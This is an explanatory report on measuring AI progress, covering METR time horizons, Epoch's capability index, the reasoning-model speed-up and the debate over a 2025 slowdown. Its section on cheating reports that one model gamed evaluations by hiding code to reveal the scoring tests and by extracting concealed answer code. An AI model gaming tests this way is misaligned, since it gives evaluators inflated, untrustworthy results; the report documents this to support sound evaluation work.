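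METR updated its estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that progress in the skills needed for AI research was also becoming harder to measure.

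The fall in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months doesn't show that progress accelerated during 2026, because the two figures come from different tasks and Time Horizon 1.1 had already given an even shorter doubling time, 89 days, for models released since 2024. The update is stronger evidence against a slowdown. Early in the year, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and sketched a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but the November figures don't show one.

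Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, so reaching 167 would take just over two doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would get there in mid-2027. Even at the original pace of seven months per doubling, it would get there around the start of 2028, before the projected range begins.

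### Projecting to the end of 2026

Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the original tasks when Anthropic released it in late November 2025. The end of 2026 was about 13 months away, so with a doubling time of d months the projected horizon is

H = 4.8 × 2^(13/d) hours

| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
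|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.9 | About 17 hours |
| 4.3 months | 3.0 | About 39 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 | About 59 hours |

Someone extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend would have expected models to complete two days' work, or a week's work or more if they used only the recent trend.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose long-range forecasts Google DeepMind had cited in its safety plan, forecast the length of tasks AI could complete by the end of the year. As Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent progress might have been faster. Cotra therefore raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Starting from 4.8 hours, the median implies a doubling time of 5.6 months, between the old trend and the new one. About two weeks later, METR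 released Time Horizon 1.1, and its 4.3-month doubling time leads almost exactly to Cotra's 80th percentile.

By 5 March, Cotra, who had joined METR, considered the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra put little weight on that exact number and more on the raw results. Of the test's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written, though imperfectly, a C compiler and a web browser, which are very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if that could be measured.

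The revision was smaller than it looks. Growing from 12 hours to 100 takes just over three doublings, or about one every 3.4 months, which is close to the rate METR reported in November. Most of the difference from the 59 hours in the table comes from the starting point, because the same 3.6-month doubling time gives about 91 hours if the projection starts from Opus 4.6. A projection will be too high or too low if the model it starts from happens to score above or below the trend.

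The November 2026 figure of about 40 hours is well above Cotra's January median and well below the March guess, though the comparison involves two different sets of tasks. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build similar tasks that were long enough to measure the year's models.

### Few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. The upper end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task, so that figure is an extrapolation. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that the intervals are too wide to separate even obviously different models. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart, but their intervals overlap substantially.

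Kwa and colleagues answered this kind of objection by noting that all the models attempt the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too high. Errors that models share raise or lower the whole trend line without changing its slope much, so the doubling time is more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon.

The reply is weaker for the newest models. In a March analysis, METR (2026) recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Still, the error was specific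 to one model, and it affected the end of the trend line.

METR's estimates also depend on the curve it fits to the results. Its formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models sometimes fail them. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's record. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March, METR also corrected a mistake it had found in its calculation, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

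The logistic curve is only one possible model of how AI fails. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to an online collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper concluded that a horizon summarizes a model's performance on one benchmark and is not a universal property of the model.

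These problems matter more for a model's exact horizon than for the dates of later milestones. Lowering recent horizons by 35% would set the trend back by about 0.6 of a doubling, which is less than three months if horizons double every 4.3 months.

### Uncertain human times

The vertical axis of METR's chart depends on how long tasks take people, and for most of the long tasks those times are estimates. METR had timed people successfully on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

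Random errors of this size probably make the best models' horizons too high, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths someone overestimated. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring the change in horizons, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task's length at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

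*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looked at a bias in the other direction. METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is hard. In the original study, about half of the 558 attempts on tasks longer than a minute or so failed. Accounting for such failures raised models' estimated horizons by 28 to 47%.

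In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%. Simple algebra explains much of this. If all human times are wrong by the same factor k, then

log(k × h) = log k + log h

so the whole line shifts and its slope stays the same. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 4.3-month doubling, that changes the date of any given milestone by about five months.

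An error in the recorded task times that grew with task length would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. The overestimated times for long tasks in METR's own analysis would instead make growth look faster than it was. Neither analysis establishes which bias is larger.

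### When a model cheats

On its standard scaffold, METR detected a higher rate of cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

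| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each way of handling cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

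METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

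The result also matters for the labs' safety plans, which depend on knowing what current models can do. In this case, one scoring decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, or more than four doublings.

### Equal multiples are not equally hard

METR's chart shows task length on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to test whether these tenfold rises represent equal gains in ability.

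METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, shared by all the models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, since two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard, and accounted for how repeated runs of the same model on the same task tend to agree. They fitted each method on part of the data and tested its predictions on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions beat the baseline, a variant of METR's method, on all 12 measures of accuracy.

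The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task was barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one, so models needed only a small gain in ability to progress from one to the other. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in early 2025. Over a stretch between those lengths, longer tasks were not much harder, which may explain some of the rapid growth measured since 2023. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, because difficulty in that range rose with length roughly as METR assumes.

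Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. When they plotted and rescaled their estimates of the models' underlying ability, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. METR's line may therefore measure ability well, even though its values in minutes and hours are less trustworthy. They warned that new, longer tasks might bring further flat or steep stretches. A modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from one working week to several in a flat stretch, while in a steep one the horizon could stall even as the model kept improving.

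### Very long tasks and real work

Task length may become a less useful measure beyond a week or so, because longer projects are usually easier to divide. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, since each step depends on the last. A month-long software project divides more easily, and year-long projects nearly always consist of smaller pieces. METR already excludes tasks that split trivially. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra considered whether agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, could handle projects of any size if some of them managed the others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. If so, agents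 with a two-week horizon could complete many software projects that are much longer than two weeks.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features that make real work difficult, such as novelty and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. A program could still score even the messier tasks, and METR had confirmed that a person could complete each one.

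*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections came from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons, which may account for some of the gap. Staff at the two companies also know their own projects well, and METR had warned that its horizons should not apply to people with that much context.

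Those differences could explain a large but constant gap. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real-world performance would reach a given level five doublings later, or about 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. Naam also reported that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If the gap keeps widening, dates taken from METR's chart will be more than 18 months too early, but four months of data from one company are too few to tell whether it will.

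## Were reasoning models a sudden jump or a faster trend?

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their own within six months. These models relied on a new training technique, which tested the plans of labs that expected gradual progress because it arrived partway through the period those plans covered.

### New inputs

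Before o1, developers used nearly all of a model's training computation for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers a problem that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical answer or a coding task with tests. Training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, so a lab can repeat the process on as many checkable problems as it can collect. Earlier models could also write out their steps when asked, but they had received much less feedback on whether those steps worked.

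Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer. They may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, and developers can often get better answers by letting them reason longer.

Both changes affect the equation for progress per year. Write p for the computation a lab spends on pretraining, r for what it spends on reinforcement learning, and a for what the model spends on each answer. Then

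dC/dt = (∂C/∂p)(dp/dt) + (∂C/∂r)(dr/dt) + (∂C/∂a)(da/dt)

Each term is the gain from one more unit of an input, multiplied by how fast that input is growing. The last two terms were small until 2024. Once labs began increasing r and a rapidly, capability could rise faster each year even without a sudden increase in the gain per unit of any input. This is consistent with approximate continuity, because Google DeepMind's plan ruled out only jumps relative to inputs.

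### Fitting one line or two

Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. Epoch AI set the scale's units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, and it gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers reporting only their best results. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its own data haven't changed.

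Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single straight line to the scores, then two connected lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The two lines fitted best with the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

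Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. The broken line came out ahead by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on random resamples of the data, the broken line did better about 90% of the time on one score and 80% on the other. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but its exact size is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. The result also isn't independent of the April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues had found, since both come from much the same benchmarks.

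Reasoning models released from September 2024 could have caused the break, even though its estimated date was in April and the interval for that date ended on 19 August, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. Epoch AI had required the two lines to meet, so they could not show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and extending the steeper line backwards makes it cross the other in about February 2024.

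Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, though later and by less. Epoch AI dated the change to October 2024 and estimated that growth became 40% faster.

A broken line isn't the only alternative to a straight one, because progress might have been accelerating smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures:

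- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a straight line fitted to the data from 2023 onwards. Across all three, the best predictor was separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the data don't show whether the trend changed abruptly in 2024.

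WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

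By September 2026, Epoch AI's separate lines rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Over two years, those rates yield 28 points and 12 points, and the 16-point difference would have taken more than two and a half years at the slower rate. The broken line yields 31 points over two years at its rate after the break, compared with 17 at its earlier rate.

The figure of 6 points a year probably overstates the contrast. Epoch AI started that line at GPT-4, which was far ahead of its time. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) described GPT-4's stay at the top of the index as a record. Claude 3 Opus overtook it almost a year later, by only 0.3 points. From then until GPT-4.5, in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points in a year. Much of the speed-up therefore also occurred in models that Epoch AI classed as non-reasoning, perhaps because labs were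 using more reinforcement learning on those too.

### Was the surprise tolerable?

Shah and colleagues could accept a sudden improvement if it was not too large, too frequent or too general. On the day o1-preview came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its other line at 132.6. That puts the step at 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The first gain from reasoning models was smaller on longer practical tasks. In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduced, o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released that June. In October, an updated Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. Google DeepMind's rough marker for a jump was a rise from chance to above 90%, and neither of these gains is close to that, though a single mathematics benchmark could have moved much more than the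 average.

DeepSeek's models allow a more direct test of approximate continuity, because the company built its reasoning model, R1, on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. By Epoch AI's estimates, the reasoning training added only about 18% to the computation already used. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, a gain about as large as non-reasoning models made in a year, during which labs typically quadrupled their training computation and also improved their methods. Anyone tracking training computation alone would have seen a jump. The jump is smaller if one also counts the research behind the method and the extra computation per answer, but how much smaller depends on how one combines these different inputs. On METR's tasks, the time horizon rose only from 18 minutes to 27, with widely overlapping margins of error.

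Epoch AI found one break in the trend across four years of data, which is rare enough for a lab to mount an emergency effort each time.

The improvement fit less well with the third condition, that a surprise should be confined to a narrow skill. Reasoning training improved performance in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks together, and the gains have stayed fairly even. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored 166 on the ECI, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. The six-point gap between mathematics and software is about five months of progress at the current rate.

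Other weaknesses persisted. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Reasoning models were therefore a broad surprise on checkable work, but they did not remove every bottleneck at once.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the faster trend?

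Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes non-public benchmarks, and its models' scores had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview scored well above it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum essay, reported Anthropic's estimates of how much the slope changed. If the change came at Opus 4.5, progress sped up 1.86 times, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it came at Opus 4.6, progress sped up 4.28 times, to 67.4 points a year. The large gap between these estimates suggests that they depend almost entirely on one model.

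Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the evidence that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. On Epoch AI's index, outside estimates put its score at about 161, in line with the existing trend. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more programming and agentic tasks, which involve many steps and the use of tools, while Epoch AI's depended more on mathematics at the top end.

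Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the ECI.
- Anthropic had increased training computation by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested a model about five times larger.
- AI was acquiring general skills in planning and correcting errors, so progress on long tasks would keep accelerating.
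- AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to speed up progress about threefold.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, also thought a larger model should land above a trend set by smaller ones. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to AI.

One of Todd's tests was whether the next one or two major releases would also be above trend on the ECI. Epoch AI has since published enough scores to check.

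| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Epoch AI's trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (outside estimate) | 7 April | About 161 | 159.5 | About +1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | 165–166 | About 0 |

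All of these are well within the trend's margin of error, which runs from about three points below the line to five above. Epoch AI used the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 to help fit the line. Astra is a fairer test because it had no score when Epoch AI downloaded the data, and it later scored within a point of the line.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's earlier trend. When Anthropic later released Mythos 5, it said the model's abilities in AI research and development were on the expected trendline.

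In cybersecurity, by contrast, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos 5 then scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, so the lead did not keep growing at that rate. Shah and colleagues had considered narrow surprises like this one tolerable because a model's other weaknesses would limit the harm, but that reasoning is less reassuring when the narrow skill is itself dangerous.

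The trend rises to about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change in the index's statistical method on 4 November, which makes the trend harder to test against newer models.

### A temporary catch-up or a lasting change?

The faster trend may last only while the computation used for reinforcement learning grows from a small base. If a lab uses 5% of its training computation for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year while its total grows fourfold, the share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. Soon after that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total, and progress should slow unless another source of improvement replaces it. Cost also limits how much computation labs can use for each answer.

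On this account, some slowing should have appeared by now. Epoch AI put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining computation for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and at somewhere between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that at least one lab may have used up much of the easy growth in 2025. The ECI trend still continued at about the same rate through September 2026, and METR's November update didn't show a return to slower growth either.

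Other inputs may now be driving progress. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI credited research on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September, tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning. It estimated a 50% time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to give a reliable figure. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had forecast about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Longer written reasoning can't account for that improvement. The result is also a reason for caution about relying on smooth trends, because the model reached a level in 2026 that its testers had expected around 2030.

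So far the evidence favours a lasting speed-up, though two years of data can't rule out a later slowdown. Even if progress returned to 6 points a year tomorrow, models would still be more than two years ahead of where the slower trend would have put them.

### Do the points mean anything?

All these comparisons of slopes assume that a point on the ECI represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) denies that any existing measure of AI has this property. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same difference in temperature whether it starts from 0 or 50, but nobody can show that a model going from 130 to 140 on the ECI improves as much as one going from 150 to 160.

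The ECI's spacing comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to convert benchmark scores into capability. Researchers could choose a different curve, or a different one for each benchmark, and get the same ranking of models with different gaps between them. If g is any function that always increases, then g(C) ranks the models exactly as C does, but its rate of progress is

dg/dt = g′(C) × dC/dt

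A steady rise in C becomes an acceleration if g gets steeper and a slowdown if it gets flatter. The ECI and METR's time horizon illustrate this. Epoch AI found that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, the same rate METR estimated in January. The two measures contain nearly the same information, even though the ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially.

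If time horizons are taken literally as amounts of capability, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, because it more than doubled the horizon. Lewis found this implausible. Epoch AI claims that equal gains on the ECI should in theory be equally "impressive", and it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

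This argument alone doesn't explain away the 2024 break, because a smooth change of scale would curve a straight line but not abruptly change its slope. Lewis therefore suggested more specifically that the benchmarks changed in 2024, when developers began releasing many that test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate stronger models from weaker ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks do. If the ECI doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up.

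METR's test could have the same flaw. It joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, where small gains in reliability at each step compound. Scores may therefore rise faster once models reach the longer tasks, and the break in METR's data comes at about that point. If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's time horizon do not independently confirm each other, and WeirdML V2, a single, unchanged test, is the better guide.

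Lewis called this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if models really had accelerated and Epoch AI's method had handled the newer benchmarks correctly. Changing benchmarks also can't easily explain the DeepSeek comparison, since the two models came out less than a month apart.

Claims about which model is better hold despite this objection. R1 was better than V3. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model of February 2025, scored below the full version of o1 from two months earlier. If the outside estimate for Mythos Preview is right, GPT-5.5 Pro matched it on general benchmarks sixteen days later, which is a reason to doubt a lasting break in the trend, whatever the scale's units mean. But claims that progress "nearly doubled", or that one model was a bigger leap than another, depend on accepting Epoch AI's scale.

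Approximate continuity has the same weakness, because ruling out large jumps in general capability requires a unit to measure them in. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post, recommends tracking specific milestones and putting models' outputs side by side instead of reducing progress to one number. Google DeepMind's marker of a rise from chance to above 90% can work this way if a lab applies it to a fixed task that matters in its own right, such as breaking into a particular kind of network.

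## Was there a slowdown in 2025?

Throughout 2025, benchmark scores rose at the faster rate that began with reasoning models. Many journalists, critics and forecasters nevertheless concluded that AI progress was slowing or had stalled.

### How the doubts built up

The first doubts concerned pretraining. In *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (Reuters, 11 November 2024), Ilya Sutskever said that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had been one of the earliest advocates of scaling. He had left OpenAI that year and founded a new lab.

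Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that month that three labs were getting less than they expected from larger models. OpenAI's Orion had done poorly on unfamiliar coding questions and looked like a smaller advance than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

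OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) reported, citing two former employees, that the company had originally meant the model to be GPT-5. GPT-4.5 cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, said that pure scaling was hitting a wall. In *Hot take*, he also noted that one respected forecaster had responded to the release by predicting a later date for AGI.

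OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), published on 12 August, described it as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. New Scientist and the Financial Times ran similar headlines, which Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected and disputed. People who tested the model were more divided. Understanding AI reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert called it "phenomenal", while Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Wildeford's *GPT-5* described a consensus among trusted testers that the model was an incremental improvement.

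Forecasters also moved their dates later. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected arrival of strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, added one to two years to its forecast, which had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AGI was not imminent, because models could not keep learning on the job as people do. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast that AGI was still a decade away, a view Mowshowitz discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

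### The strongest case for a slowdown

The best technical argument was that reasoning models had brought a large gain that labs could not repeat. Wiblin set it out in January 2026:

- More than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Going from almost no thinking time to a minute per question was affordable, but the world didn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or 100 minutes.
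- Reinforcement learning was extremely inefficient. A model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this training might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining, so labs could not afford another thousandfold increase.
- Training on mathematics and code had not produced a general ability to do messier work, such as booking a flight or organizing an event.

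If pretraining was also yielding less, labs had no obvious source for the next big improvement. This was a reason to expect slower progress in 2026, even if progress hadn't slowed yet. Wiblin thought the ECI ruled out a slowdown up to that point. He also had doubts about the forecast, because labs had repeatedly found something new to scale when an older method ran into diminishing returns.

Public discussion often combined four claims, any of which could be true while the others were false: that pretraining gains were shrinking, that new models felt less impressive, that AI wasn't making workers more productive, and that general progress was slowing. For example, the day before GPT-4.5 came out, Marcus cited both the poor prospects for pure scaling and generative AI's minimal effect on productivity in *GPT 4.5 is no GPT-5*.

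### Were pretraining gains shrinking?

Some diminishing returns were always part of the scaling laws. In a simple version, a model's prediction error E depends on its training computation C as

E = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^(−b). A lab therefore has to spend ten times as much for each further proportional improvement, even when the law holds perfectly. The reports of late 2024 were more troubling because they described models that fell short of what their developers expected for their size.

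GPT-4.5 gave outsiders their first chance to check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) included scores for GPT-4o, the older model that most people used, and for o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
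| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Pretraining was clearly still producing gains, since GPT-4.5, which did no reasoning, beat GPT-4o on every test. But reasoning training could raise most of these scores with much less computation. A lab with limited computation therefore had good reason to move it from pretraining to reasoning training, whether or not the scaling laws still held.

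Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. Critics who treated GPT-5 as a failed test of scaling were therefore judging a model that OpenAI had not scaled up. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the disappointment was real but temporary, since pretraining seems to have contributed to the gains of both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a lab has enough chips to pretrain a new largest model.

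### Why did GPT-5 feel like a small step?

GPT-5 disappointed many users because its name had led them to expect more. It came out 29 months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI found major benchmark gains between the two models, as well as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch used different benchmarks for the two comparisons because the older ones had become too easy, so its analysis can't show that the two advances were equally large.

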